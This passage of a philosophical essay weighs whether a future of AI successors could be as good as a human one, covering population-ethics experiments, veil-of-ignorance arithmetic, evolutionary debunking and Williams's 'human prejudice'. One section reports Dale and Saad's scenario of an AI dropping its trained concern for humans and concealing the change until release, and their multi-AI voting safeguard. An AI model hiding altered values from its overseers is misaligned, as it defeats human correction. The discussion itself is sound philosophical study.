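| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Increasing the population from a million to a billion raised the gut reaction by only 0.04, which is roughly what Huemer would expect from people who can't imagine large numbers. The shift after reflection also slightly supports his view, though participants told to think hard may guess that they are expected to multiply. Even after reflection, most people weren't drawn to the larger population when its members were only half as happy, although a happiness of 50 is still far above a life barely worth living.

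In the strangest result, participants preferred to add new suffering people to a world where everyone suffers if this raised average welfare. Adding them helps none of the existing people and creates more suffering. But it improves the prospects of someone who imagines waking up as a random inhabitant, so this may be the clearest evidence of the egoistic bias in the experiments. Here, too, participants put more weight on total welfare when prompted to reflect.

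In other experiments in the series, participants thought it good to add a happy person to a world and about equally bad to add an unhappy one. This judgment conflicts with the person-affecting view that creating happy people is morally neutral. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the reviewer Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in this finding, because people might answer differently if the choice included other possible populations.

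### Existence bias

A different bias would distort how people judge the value of existing at all. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that is kind, understands ethics better than we do and respects our values. It studies sentient life and finds much more suffering and frustration than the creatures themselves notice. It also finds that we regard relieving suffering as more urgent than making happy people happier. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if there were no more conscious beings on Earth. Humans can't accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, which makes them do almost anything to go on existing, even when it isn't in their interest. He thinks evolution built this craving into our nervous systems.

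Metzinger isn't making a prediction, and he admits that his premise about the amount of suffering may be false. He also suggests that a superintelligence might instead change our brains so that our lives became worth living.

Existence bias might make people overrate how well their lives go. Suppose we think an average human life is worth 30 when it is really worth −10. A galaxy full of humans would then be worse than an empty one, and nobody could defend human survival on the grounds that it produces welfare. A populated future might still be good if the inhabitants were successors whose designers had left out craving and misery. Metzinger's superintelligence has no existence bias and would readily end its own existence if it saw good reason to. The argument could therefore favour successors, although Metzinger has long wanted a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness because doing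 so might multiply suffering.

The bias might instead make existence feel better than non-existence regardless of how life goes. That would cast doubt on the preference for any populated future, including one full of successors, over an empty one. Unless people think of humanity as an extension of themselves, it would give no reason to doubt the preference for humans over successors, since somebody exists either way. Tännsjö, who thinks it "of the utmost importance" that happy sentient life continues on Earth, could reply that he is asking specifically for happy life.

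The experiments by Caviola and colleagues show only faint signs of this second kind of bias. Participants thought that adding a person whose life was exactly neutral made a world of a million people slightly better (4.23, where 4 means no change). Their median ideal size for a civilisation of unhappy people was 100, when one might have expected zero. But they set a fairly high standard for a world to be better than nothing. On average, they said that about 75 per cent of people would have to be happy if happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, and about 62 per cent if the feelings were mild and exactly equal in strength. People may cling to their own lives without thinking that strangers' lives are worth creating regardless of how much unhappiness results.

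Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, thinks the concept has merit but objects that Metzinger considers only suffering and happiness, not people's goals or what gives their lives meaning. A woman who would put up with ten bad years to finish a novel wants something other than pleasant experiences, and may not have miscalculated. Metzinger makes this objection harder to answer by denying that there are moral facts. If there are none, the craving to exist can be a mistake only by the standard of something else we value, and he has to explain why that other value should take priority. Gloor points out that an AI that inferred our values from our choices would never conclude that we were biased.

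If existence bias is real, it also weakens arguments by Huemer and Tännsjö. Huemer says that the people at a welfare of 1 in A+ would be glad that their world exists, and Tännsjö similarly appeals to the gratitude of the people he adds. But creatures with a strong craving to exist might be just as glad at −1, so their gratitude isn't good evidence that their lives are worth living.

### The veil of ignorance

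The usual remedy for self-interest is to make people choose without knowing who they are. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides the position they will occupy. They can't safely favour the rich, for example, because they may turn out to be poor. They still choose out of self-interest, but they have to take everybody into account.

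Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested this in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Participants in the veil condition first said what they would want a decision-maker to do if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. They then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma. The control group judged only the ordinary version.

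In one experiment, participants chose whether a real $200 donation would go to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to one that would help people in India, as Huang explained in an interview for Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020). The researchers asked the veil group to imagine a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. This group was more likely to give to the Indian charity. The veil also led people to make more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a question about self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, thinking about probabilities and general perspective-taking do not explain the effect.

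Huang (2020), a follow-up study, examined interests closer to those at stake in the dispute over successors. It asked who should get a ventilator if hospitals ran short during the Covid pandemic. Older participants tended to oppose favouring younger patients, but they tended to support it when they considered the choice as if they did not know whether they were old or young, and the self-serving difference between older and younger participants disappeared.

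People behind the veil do not always choose the greatest total, though. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, describes a later study by Google DeepMind researchers in which people behind the veil gave priority to helping the least advantaged. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their results support consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. That inference is weak because their dilemmas gave people better odds of being in the larger group, so anyone who wanted the best chance for themselves would choose to help that group, whatever they thought about ethics.

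### Who stands behind the veil

In all these experiments, the affected people exist regardless of the decision. When the choice determines who will exist, someone first has to decide which beings a person behind the veil might turn out to be. The example below has three possible futures, with made-up numbers. In the first, ten billion living humans get very long lives but have no children. In the second, humans have descendants and share resources with them. In the third, the living humans are moderately well off, have no children and are followed by a large population of conscious successors.

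| Future | Ten billion living humans | Descendants | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lives | 100 each | None | None |
| Human expansion | 60 each | 90 billion at 60 | None |
| Successor expansion | 40 each | None | 900 billion at 20 |

The next table shows the welfare that a person behind the veil can expect. It counts never existing as zero.

| Who the person might be | Long lives | Human expansion | Successor expansion |
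|---|---|---|---|
| One of the living humans | **100** | 60 | 40 |
| Any human who exists in at least one future | 10 | **60** | 4 |
| Any human or successor who exists in at least one future | 1 | 6 | **18.4** |
| A random inhabitant of whichever future comes about | **100** | 60 | 20.2 |

Each future comes out best under at least one version of the veil, although nobody's welfare changes between versions. A veil that covers only living humans gives the same answer as their combined self-interest. Adding possible humans favours having descendants, and adding possible successors favours successors, even though each successor's life is only a third as good as a life in the human expansion. So people who say they judged the future impartially from behind a veil may have determined the answer by choosing whom to include.

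The third version favours large populations because they give a person a better chance of existing. Of the trillion beings in the example, 1 per cent exist in the first future, 10 per cent in the second and 91 per cent in the third. In general, if *N* beings might exist and a future contains *n* of them with an average welfare of *w*, the expected welfare of a person behind the veil is *nw*/*N*. Since *N* is the same for every future, the ranking depends only on total welfare, *nw*. A veil over all possible people therefore ranks futures as total utilitarianism does, and it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the ten billion people in Parfit's A would also exist in Z, the expected welfare is 0.5 in A and 1 in Z.

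If the person is guaranteed to exist, as in the last row, the ranking depends on average welfare instead. It again has the unattractive implications of the average view, for example, that adding people who suffer slightly less than everyone else is an improvement.

A defender of the person-affecting view would reject any veil that includes merely possible people. Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people, and he thinks that someone who is never born has no level of welfare. The zeros in the calculation would then be meaningless. Existence bias adds a practical worry, since a living person told they have a 99 per cent chance of never existing may react as if they were that likely to die. That would push them towards the most crowded future for a reason that doesn't apply to anybody who is never born.

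People who give priority to the worst off, as the DeepMind participants did, would choose differently again. They would choose the first future, with long lives, because its worst life is worth 100, compared with 60 in the second and 20 in the third. But if never existing counts as the worst position, every future leaves somebody in that position, so the rule can't rank the futures.

All these figures assume that the successors are conscious. If *p* is the chance that they are, the third future offers 0.4 + 18*p* under the widest veil. The human expansion offers 6, so it is the better bet when *p* is below about 31 per cent.

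## Whether human-centred intuitions are evidence

People behind a veil of ignorance still have human moral intuitions. If the human galaxy seems better to them, that may be because it is better, or because natural selection would have made them feel that way whether or not it is.

### The debunking argument

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and in fact one species of baobab does grow wild there. But you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have convinced you whether or not it was true.

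According to the debunking argument, evolution did something similar to all of us:

1. Evolution favoured ancestors who cared about themselves, their kin and their group, and this is why people feel that a human future would be better.
2. It would have favoured them whether or not humans matter more than other minds.
3. If we would have a feeling whether or not it was accurate, the feeling is no evidence.
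4. So the feeling that a human future would be better is no evidence that it would be.

This version combines the work of several philosophers. Guy Kahane described the general pattern in 2011. The first premise is that a belief has a certain cause, and the second is that this cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Much of the evolutionary detail comes from Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) and Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Singer starts from David Hume's remark that a man loves his children better than his nephews, and his nephews better than his cousins. Hume couldn't explain this order, but we now know that close relatives share more genes, so genes for such preferences tend to spread. Street adds that our values could have been very different. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill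 other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

The conclusion is only that this feeling isn't evidence about which future is better, not that a successor future would be as good as a human one. Even that is strictly true only if evolution fully explains the feeling. Suppose 80 per cent of people would prefer the human future because of evolution, whatever the truth, while the other 20 per cent judge it on its merits and are right three times out of four. If the human future is better, 95 per cent of people will say so, and if it isn't, 85 per cent still will. One person's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that it is better by only about 1.1. But anyone who disagrees must belong to the 20 per cent, so their opinion triples the odds that it isn't. On these numbers we learn more from a dissenter than from someone in the majority, unless something else explains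 the dissent, such as the hope of becoming a digital mind.

### Whether evolution explains the feeling

Singer's own account counts against the claim that evolution explains the preference for a human future. He says that caring about others merely because they belonged to the same species gave nobody an evolutionary advantage. Species replace one another too slowly and too rarely for that, and early humans struggled mostly against other humans. Natural selection can therefore explain why a woman would rescue her daughter before a stranger, and perhaps why she would fight for her village, but it doesn't directly explain why she cares whether the beings living around distant stars in a million years are human.

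The usual fix is to treat concern for humanity as group loyalty extended to all humans. Street says people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse, which would have directed their help towards relatives and those likely to return it. Dale and Saad mention the philosopher François Jaquet, who traces speciesist beliefs to such tribal tendencies. People can feel that all of humanity is their tribe when the rivals are machines.

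This is plausible, but tribal feeling doesn't determine who belongs to the tribe. People count their dogs as family and the next village as enemies, and Moravec and Minsky included robots. If the same instinct makes one person loyal to humans and another loyal to "mind children", it can't fully explain why the first person prefers humans. Culture and beliefs about what machines are like must also explain much of that preference. If tracing a feeling to this instinct discredits it, Minsky's feelings are discredited as much as anyone else's.

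Street argues that people think killing a human is much more serious than killing an animal because ancestors who judged this way left more descendants. That could explain some of the horror at a violent takeover. It is less helpful in explaining reactions to the case where humanity dwindles comfortably over five centuries, because that case involves no killing.

### Whether the truth could have played a part

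Street argues against moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone values. A realist has to say how evolution relates to those truths, and Street thinks both possible answers fail. If there is no relation, evolution has shaped our values without regard to moral truths, and the two would match only by an astonishing coincidence, as if a boat bound for Bermuda had drifted there on wind and tides. If there is a relation, it must be that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

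Street calls this second answer the tracking account, and she thinks it is bad science. Noticing a fire or a predator helps people survive because either can kill them, but a moral truth can't physically harm anyone. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children left more descendants because they fed their children, and adding that the feeling was correct explains nothing further.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are all flawed. Even if he is right, the account supports the human-centred intuition only if evolution tracked the truth about how human and artificial civilisations compare. Our ancestors could well have benefited from an ability to notice what they owed to their children, or to a neighbour who shared his food. But since there were no artificial civilisations, they could not have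 benefited from an ability to compare them with human ones.

A realist could also say that people don't simply obey their instincts, and that reflection can correct for evolution's influence. Street answers that we can test our values only against our other values, which evolution has contaminated too. This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because we can check our senses only by using our senses, and we still discover that a stick that looks bent in water is straight. But reflection won't find an error that runs through all our values, and a preference for humans could be such an error.

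### What happens to the impartial case

If the debunking argument is strong enough to defeat the preference for humans, it may also defeat the case for successors. That case assumes that happy lives are good and painful ones bad. Evolution explains this belief at least as easily as it explains love of kin, since animals that didn't mind being burned would have been less likely to survive and reproduce. Kahane and other philosophers worry that debunking arguments apply to far more of our beliefs than their users intend.

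A defender of the impartial case could say that pain is different, because anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad. Street's reply depends on how pain is defined. If a sensation is a pain only when the creature feels some push to make it stop, then the badness of pain depends on the creature's attitude, which is what realists are supposed to deny. If the definition doesn't require that push, a creature could have the same sensation and enjoy it, as we enjoy a massage. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they still have the sensation but no longer mind it. If a patient came to like it, we could hardly insist that it was still bad for him.

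Realists can accept the first definition. They usually deny that the badness of pain depends on anyone's opinions about pain, and an animal can hate being burned without having any opinions. This seems right, and it supports the impartial case, because successors who hated some of their experiences would have reason to avoid them whatever we thought. The preference for humans has no similar support, because nobody experiences the superiority of a human galaxy in the way they experience a burn.

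Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can escape Street's dilemma one way if a given moral claim is true and another way if it is false. If pain is bad, for example, then evolution has given us a roughly accurate view of pain, even though it did not select for accuracy. This defence works less well for the belief that a human future is better. Both sides in the dispute over successors will grant that pain is bad, but a defender of humanity who starts by assuming that a human future is better has assumed the conclusion.

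In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Ancestors who gave strangers' good the same weight as their own would have left fewer descendants, so people who accept the principle have presumably reached it by reasoning.

Singer's earlier paper makes a similar argument about runaway trolleys. Most people would throw a switch to divert a trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who later worked on the veil experiments, scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the violence was close and personal, and the few people who approved of such violence took longer to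 answer. Singer infers that they felt the same revulsion as everyone else but overcame it by reasoning. He sees no moral significance in the fact that humans have always been able to push each other, whereas switches are recent.

However, an intuition that is bad for survival can still be wrong. Perhaps people learn to be fair to those who can return a favour and then apply the rule to everybody because a general rule is simpler. That would explain universal benevolence without supposing that anyone had detected a moral truth. Street also thinks an ability to grasp independent moral truths is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident.

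Universal benevolence is also not enough by itself to rank the two galaxies. It requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so we have to add that pleasure is good or pain is bad. Kahane used this point in 2014 to argue that if evolution discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and that any successful defence of that belief will also work for partiality. The claim about defences is doubtful if, as I have suggested, our experience of pain supports the belief that it is bad, because no such experience supports partiality.

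Singer's own account of evolution raises a further objection. He trusts universal benevolence partly because natural selection did not favour it in our ancestors. But he says the same about concern for the human species. If this is a reason to trust universal benevolence, it should also be a reason to trust concern for the species, so his defence of impartiality may also protect the intuition that it would be terrible for humanity to end.

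In a guest blog post, the philosopher Sommers (2009) questions this practice of debunking some intuitions but not others. He says that knowing the evolutionary explanation of parental love does not undermine his love for his daughter.

### If values are not discoveries

Many anti-realists think moral intuitions are more like Sommers's love for his daughter, which evidence couldn't refute, than like factual beliefs. Street avoids her own dilemma by giving up realism. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, they don't have to match an independent truth, so it matters less that evolution shaped them. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. A different history would have given us different table manners, but that is no reason to think we are probably wrong about which fork to use.

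On this view, "the human future is better" expresses what the speaker cares about, and there is no separate fact for them to get wrong. The speaker can still be mistaken in other ways. They may wrongly believe that AIs feel nothing, or hold values that conflict. On one version of anti-realism that Street describes, a person's reasons depend on the values they would hold in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting those values to fit each other and the facts. A man who prefers the human galaxy but also insists that what a mind is made of never matters may have to give up one of these views, and he could easily be wrong about which he would keep.

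A person's values may change when she learns where they came from. Dale and Saad imagine someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong but who would drop this belief if she knew all the facts, including some about evolution. Similarly, one person who learns that her attachment to humanity is an overgrown tribal instinct may feel it weaken, while another may feel no change. An anti-realist can say that each has responded correctly by her own standards.

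The drawback is that the intuition no longer has authority over people who don't share it. If Faggella were still enthusiastic about a worthy successor after reflecting as much as he could, he wouldn't be mistaken either, and neither would a successor that compared the two galaxies and preferred its own.

In a 2025 online argument, one of Barnett's critics said that AIs probably won't care about the things humans care about, so a universe under their control would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whether "our" meant him, everyone now alive or humanity across all generations, whose values can conflict. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments, to see whether the arguments would then seem to favour an arbitrary group.

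The critic answered that caring about anything except human values makes no sense, and that strictly speaking one can care only about one's own values. The critic considered "human values" the right phrase for an argument addressed to humans. Another critic suspected Barnett of assuming some deep moral truth that AIs were as likely to discover as humans are, and asked why else he would count only beings with sentience or preferences and leave out rocks and plants.

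Barnett is an anti-realist too. He said that no moral view is objectively more reasonable than another, and that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint. He is partial to his family, his friends and many other living people, but when he thinks about future generations he mostly cares about welfare regardless of species. He can therefore object that people who value the human species aren't impartial utilitarians, which is a fair complaint against anyone who claimed to be one, but not that they have got a moral fact wrong. After he explained this, the second critic said that they broadly agreed.

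He is still right to ask whose values these are. If "our lights" means the speaker's own, the claim may be true but gives no reason to a listener with other values. If it means the values of everyone now alive, those will largely disappear within a century or so in any case. If it means the values of all humans who will ever live, nobody knows what they are. The first critic could fairly reply, as Shah did, that our descendants' values will probably be closer to ours than an AI's will, but Barnett doubts this prediction.

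Barnett also offered a choice meant to reveal what people care about. In one scenario, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new biological humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but that shows only that they care more about sparing eight billion people from misery than about the species. To find out whether they value the species at all, he would need to give everyone the hundred good years in both scenarios and vary only who comes next.

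### When to trust an intuition

Realists who treat intuitions as evidence need a way to tell good ones from bad, and anti-realists need to know which of their own they would keep. Surviving further thought counts in an intuition's favour, though people can also hold on to a mistaken intuition out of stubbornness. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most immediately said this was wrong. They gave reasons the story had already ruled out, such as inbreeding, and many stuck to their answer when those reasons failed.

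An intuition is stronger evidence if it survives the removal of things that might have caused it. The preference for humans partly passes this test, since many people dislike even a gentle end to humanity. However, the surveys of extinction didn't include a question about whether people would mind it less if conscious AIs carried on afterwards.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree have different interests. If a buyer and a seller independently name the same price for a house, it is probably about right. Most American and most Chinese respondents in those surveys called human extinction bad, but presumably all of them were human and so shared an interest in human survival. Singer warns that an intuition shared by every culture may be evidence only of our common evolutionary heritage.

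AI systems would have a different stake from ours, but their agreement or disagreement with us wouldn't be independent, because they learn from human writing and companies decide what kinds of answers to encourage. Humans' stakes also differ from one another, though by less. If people who hoped to upload their minds still thought a human future better, or people who were terrified of AI came to think a successor future better, that would be some evidence, because they would be judging against their own interests.

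Familiarity also matters, because it can give people a chance to learn when their intuitions are wrong. An experienced nurse can sometimes tell that a patient is about to get worse before she can say why, because she has seen many patients and found out what happened to them. Most of us get a little practice of this kind with promises, insults and favours, but nobody has had any with the replacement of a species. Singer distrusts our reactions to the footbridge case, even though it involves the kind of violence that humans have known longest. His view is consistent with the value of familiarity, because people can face a kind of situation for a very long time without learning when their judgments about it are wrong.

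When a case is completely new, people borrow their reactions from cases they know, as they do when they picture AIs as children or as an automated PepsiCo. The scale also makes their intuitions less reliable because, as Huemer points out, people can't really imagine large numbers. We have better reason to trust our intuitions about parts of a case than our overall feeling about which galaxy-wide future is better. Examples of these narrower intuitions are that it is bad to kill people who want to live and bad to create a mind that will suffer.

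### The reversal test

Humans run civilisation now, which may be part of why it seems right that they should. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and most in each group declined to swap. This preference for what one already has is called status quo bias.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, the test asks them whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. They had human enhancement in mind. Many people dislike the idea of making humans more intelligent but would also hate to make them less so.

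The test needs some adjustment here, because humans already run everything and can't run more. We can start from the opposite situation, in which conscious artificial minds have run a good world for ten thousand years and humans died out long ago. Explorers then find a vault of frozen human embryos. Should the minds raise the embryos, hand over civilisation to them and then let their own kind dwindle over five comfortable centuries?

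Someone who thinks a human future is simply better ought to say yes. I suspect many people would say no, or at least hesitate. If they would also refuse to hand our world over to successors, they seem to favour whoever is already in charge.

They could reply that any handover loses some value. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a successor future is worth 95, and changing from one to the other loses 10. Humans in control should refuse a handover, because it would leave 85 instead of 100, and artificial minds in control should also refuse, because it would leave 90 instead of 95. Both refusals are therefore consistent with thinking that a human future is better.

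But this reply works only if the loss from switching futures is greater than the difference in value between them. In the first example of the two galaxies, the early deaths of everyone now alive are a loss of less than 1 per cent of the human galaxy's value. If that were the whole loss, only people who thought the two futures almost equally good could give this reply, and the loss is smaller still when humanity dwindles peacefully. The risk of a botched handover could matter more. If there were a one in ten chance that civilisation would collapse for good, refusing in both directions would make sense as long as the worse future was worth at least 90 per cent of the better one. Anyone who thinks a human future is far better than a successor future still can't explain both refusals this way.

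Another reply appeals to rights. A family may stay in its house even if the neighbours would enjoy the house more, and the neighbours would have the same right if they lived there. Perhaps whoever runs a world has a similar right to go on running it. Such a right would explain both refusals without bias, but it also changes what the intuition supports. Someone who defends the artificial minds' claim as firmly as humanity's has judged that nobody may take a civilisation from its inhabitants, not that a human future is better. The inhabitants might still choose to hand it over, as a family may sell its house, and their right to refuse doesn't settle whether they should.

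People who welcome successors can take the test too. Once successors were in charge, somebody could presumably design even better minds that needed fewer resources, and Shiller's argument would then imply that the successors should be replaced. Anyone who would object to that should ask why they don't object to replacing humans.

### AI systems that meet the argument

Dale and Saad worry that an AI system might take debunking arguments more seriously than people do, who usually go on loving their children after reading one. A system trained to give human welfare special weight could later reason that this preference began as a tribal instinct in its makers, and abandon it. They don't claim that debunking arguments are sound, and call the arguments' standing extremely controversial, but even a bad argument is dangerous if a powerful system accepts it.

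They doubt that engineers could keep the arguments away from an advanced system. The premises are scattered through any large collection of text, and a system that noticed a gap might conclude that somebody had hidden the arguments because they were good. Training it to accept some debunking arguments and reject others is also risky. A system that had learned to reject favouritism towards in-groups might go on to reject the importance of friends and family, which may have similar origins. It might also question its own training, since the humans who chose its values often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. It could hide the change until after its release, as a child in a strict religious family may hide her doubts until she leaves home.

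Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little, provided that humans can correct them later, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while even a good one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. This is advice about risk, and it would hold even if our human-centred intuitions were worthless as evidence. Following it could also preserve our mistakes. Dale and Saad give the example of a bias against digital minds that exists only because of the kinds of cooperation open to our ancestors. That bias might well be a bad reason to ignore digital minds' preferences, but if it were our reason, a cautious AI would go on ignoring them until humans noticed the mistake.

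Their own proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. For example, they suggest further training three copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common sense. The three would see invented evidence that people believe early death is bad because of an evolutionary process unconnected to any moral facts. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the victim was imaginary. If the vote had to be unanimous, one vote against would save the victim.

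If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of voting to kill, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a thousand. But copies of the same model may well fall for the same arguments, and if they always voted alike, the chance would be 10 per cent. Members built and trained differently would be safer than one model filling all three roles. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach also assumes that acting wrongly is worse than doing nothing for a while. That is reasonable when the wrong action might kill everybody, but if digital minds were already suffering under human rules, every deadlocked vote would prolong their suffering.

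## Partiality towards humans as a moral position

A mother who rescues her son from a burning school before going back for another child isn't claiming that he is the better child. If people favour humanity in the same way, they don't need to show that humans are objectively better than successors, and it matters much less whether their intuitions are evidence of that. But they do have to defend the comparison between favouring one's species and favouring one's child.

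### Williams on the human prejudice

*Science and Speciesism* notes that only a minority of ethicists openly defend speciesism. The British philosopher Bernard Williams did so in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death. He argues that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People who favour humans therefore need not believe, as critics accuse them of believing, that humans have absolute importance. They need only mean that humans are "more important to us". By the same reasoning, it is a muddle to call humanity trivial because the universe is so big.

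Critics also say that "because she's human" is no better a reason than "because he's white". Williams answers that racists rarely relied on race alone once somebody demanded a justification. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and helped to keep the racist system going. People who hear that humans are in a burning building send help without looking for further claims of this kind.

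Human achievements such as literature and advanced technology do little to justify partiality towards humans. They don't explain why we may eat pigs but not each other, unless literature is simply better than whatever pigs do. Singer would judge each individual by traits such as self-awareness, regardless of species. Williams asks why those traits should matter morally if being human doesn't. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters for the same reason, since we value human beings too.

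This puts the two sides on an equal footing, but it doesn't favour humanity. A set of university lecture notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that people can also decide from an ordinary human point of view that species doesn't matter. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality and not humanity, and can only point out that their values have no firmer foundation than his own.

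Williams also attacks the ideal observer, an imaginary being whom many utilitarians use as a guide and who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that the observer would take on happiness as well. Grau doubts that any amount of pleasure would console a sane and decent person who felt all that pain. He may be right, but a doctor can judge that her hospital does more good than harm without feeling every patient's pain, and she might judge worse if she did feel it.

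Part of Williams's defence of favouring humans fails when it is applied to successors. He thinks favouring humans differs from racism partly because other animals can't ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how to treat them is already prejudiced. But an artificial mind might well ask why humans should come first. Williams recognised this difficulty with intelligent aliens, and said that anyone who thought only about how to treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

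### The aliens who know best

Williams imagines aliens who are kind, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and they have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble. They therefore plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that people already have but rarely need to spell out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

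He then supposes that the aliens decide this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who want principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure they weren't giving in to what they would call a self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer calls it fanciful to imagine that a fair and well-informed judge would find it necessary to remove us. But he says that if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would be "on the side that does what is right". Savulescu wrote in 2010 that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". He would still let people fight back, because self-interest can make it rational to abandon a moral duty, even a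 duty to die for one's country.

Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether morality could justify resistance. Self-interest also doesn't explain why some people would resist. A childless woman of ninety has almost nothing to lose if the aliens promise to wait until she is dead, but she might join the resistance anyway, out of loyalty to humanity.

Williams overlooks people who believe in universal rights. They could resist the aliens because killing people who want to live is wrong, and they would equally oppose humans who wanted to remove peaceful aliens. The story is therefore a problem mainly for utilitarians. But loyalty to humanity, unlike a belief in rights, gives people a reason to object if humanity freely dwindles over five comfortable centuries.

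Savulescu's main objection is that species is arbitrary. Being human means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain animals, and neither seems morally important. He imagines that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, which suggests that biology isn't what we value. Grau replies that people are loyal to humans in the everyday sense of the word, which is older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would be human in that sense. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also denies that Williams had a simple biological category in mind.

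This reply makes loyalty to humanity less arbitrary, but also less useful as an argument against successors. If silicon people who have always lived among us are human in the sense that matters, artificial minds that have lived among us long enough might be too.

### Panickssery's family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defended a more personal kind of loyalty in 2025. She objects to replacing humans with successors because she prefers her own kind, a preference she calls "hardwired in me from biology". People who favour successors usually ask her why value should require biological humans, and she agrees that such a requirement would be hard to justify. But she wouldn't choose to kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same about humanity. She would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were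 nearly inevitable, but she objects to choosing replacement when humans could have carried on.

Killing and forced sterilisation are wrong whoever the victims are, so her example proves less than it seems to. In a fairer version, her relatives freely decide not to have children, and a kinder, happier family eventually moves into the house. Many people would find that sad, but few would think anyone had done wrong.

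Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement in our descendants, like our evolution from apes, if each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept copies of her family evolving at high speed inside a computer and then coming out to repopulate the world. But every generation would have to live a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not just as a source of grandchildren.

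So she objects more to a break in the line of descent than to what her descendants eventually become. After enough generations, they might be as unlike us as any successor. One idea reminiscent of Parfit is that it shouldn't matter to people whether later people are literally the same as themselves. The blog post *species identity*, from the Canadian Philosophical Association, extends this idea from individuals to the species and whatever comes after it.

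It is hard to say when one generation has endorsed the next. A commenter on Panickssery's post said that his 2010 self would have been horrified by who he was in 2025, and that he fought the changes for months but now fully endorses them. If later approval is enough, almost any change could qualify, including one that works by altering what people approve of. Requiring approval beforehand would have allowed our great-great-grandparents to reject us, and they might have done so.

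### Whether an innate preference deserves respect

Another commenter objected that people don't have to endorse the drives they are born with. He said he also had a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and worked hard to suppress it. Someone replied that the comparison was misleading, because aggression undermines our other aims and a preference for humans need not. The first commenter answered that such a preference would undermine his aims, because he wanted joy in every form and many kinds of mind, and a world with no room for conscious AIs would have less of both. He did not favour replacement. Before accepting a successor, he would want to meet it and feel the joy he feels when he watches a child play.

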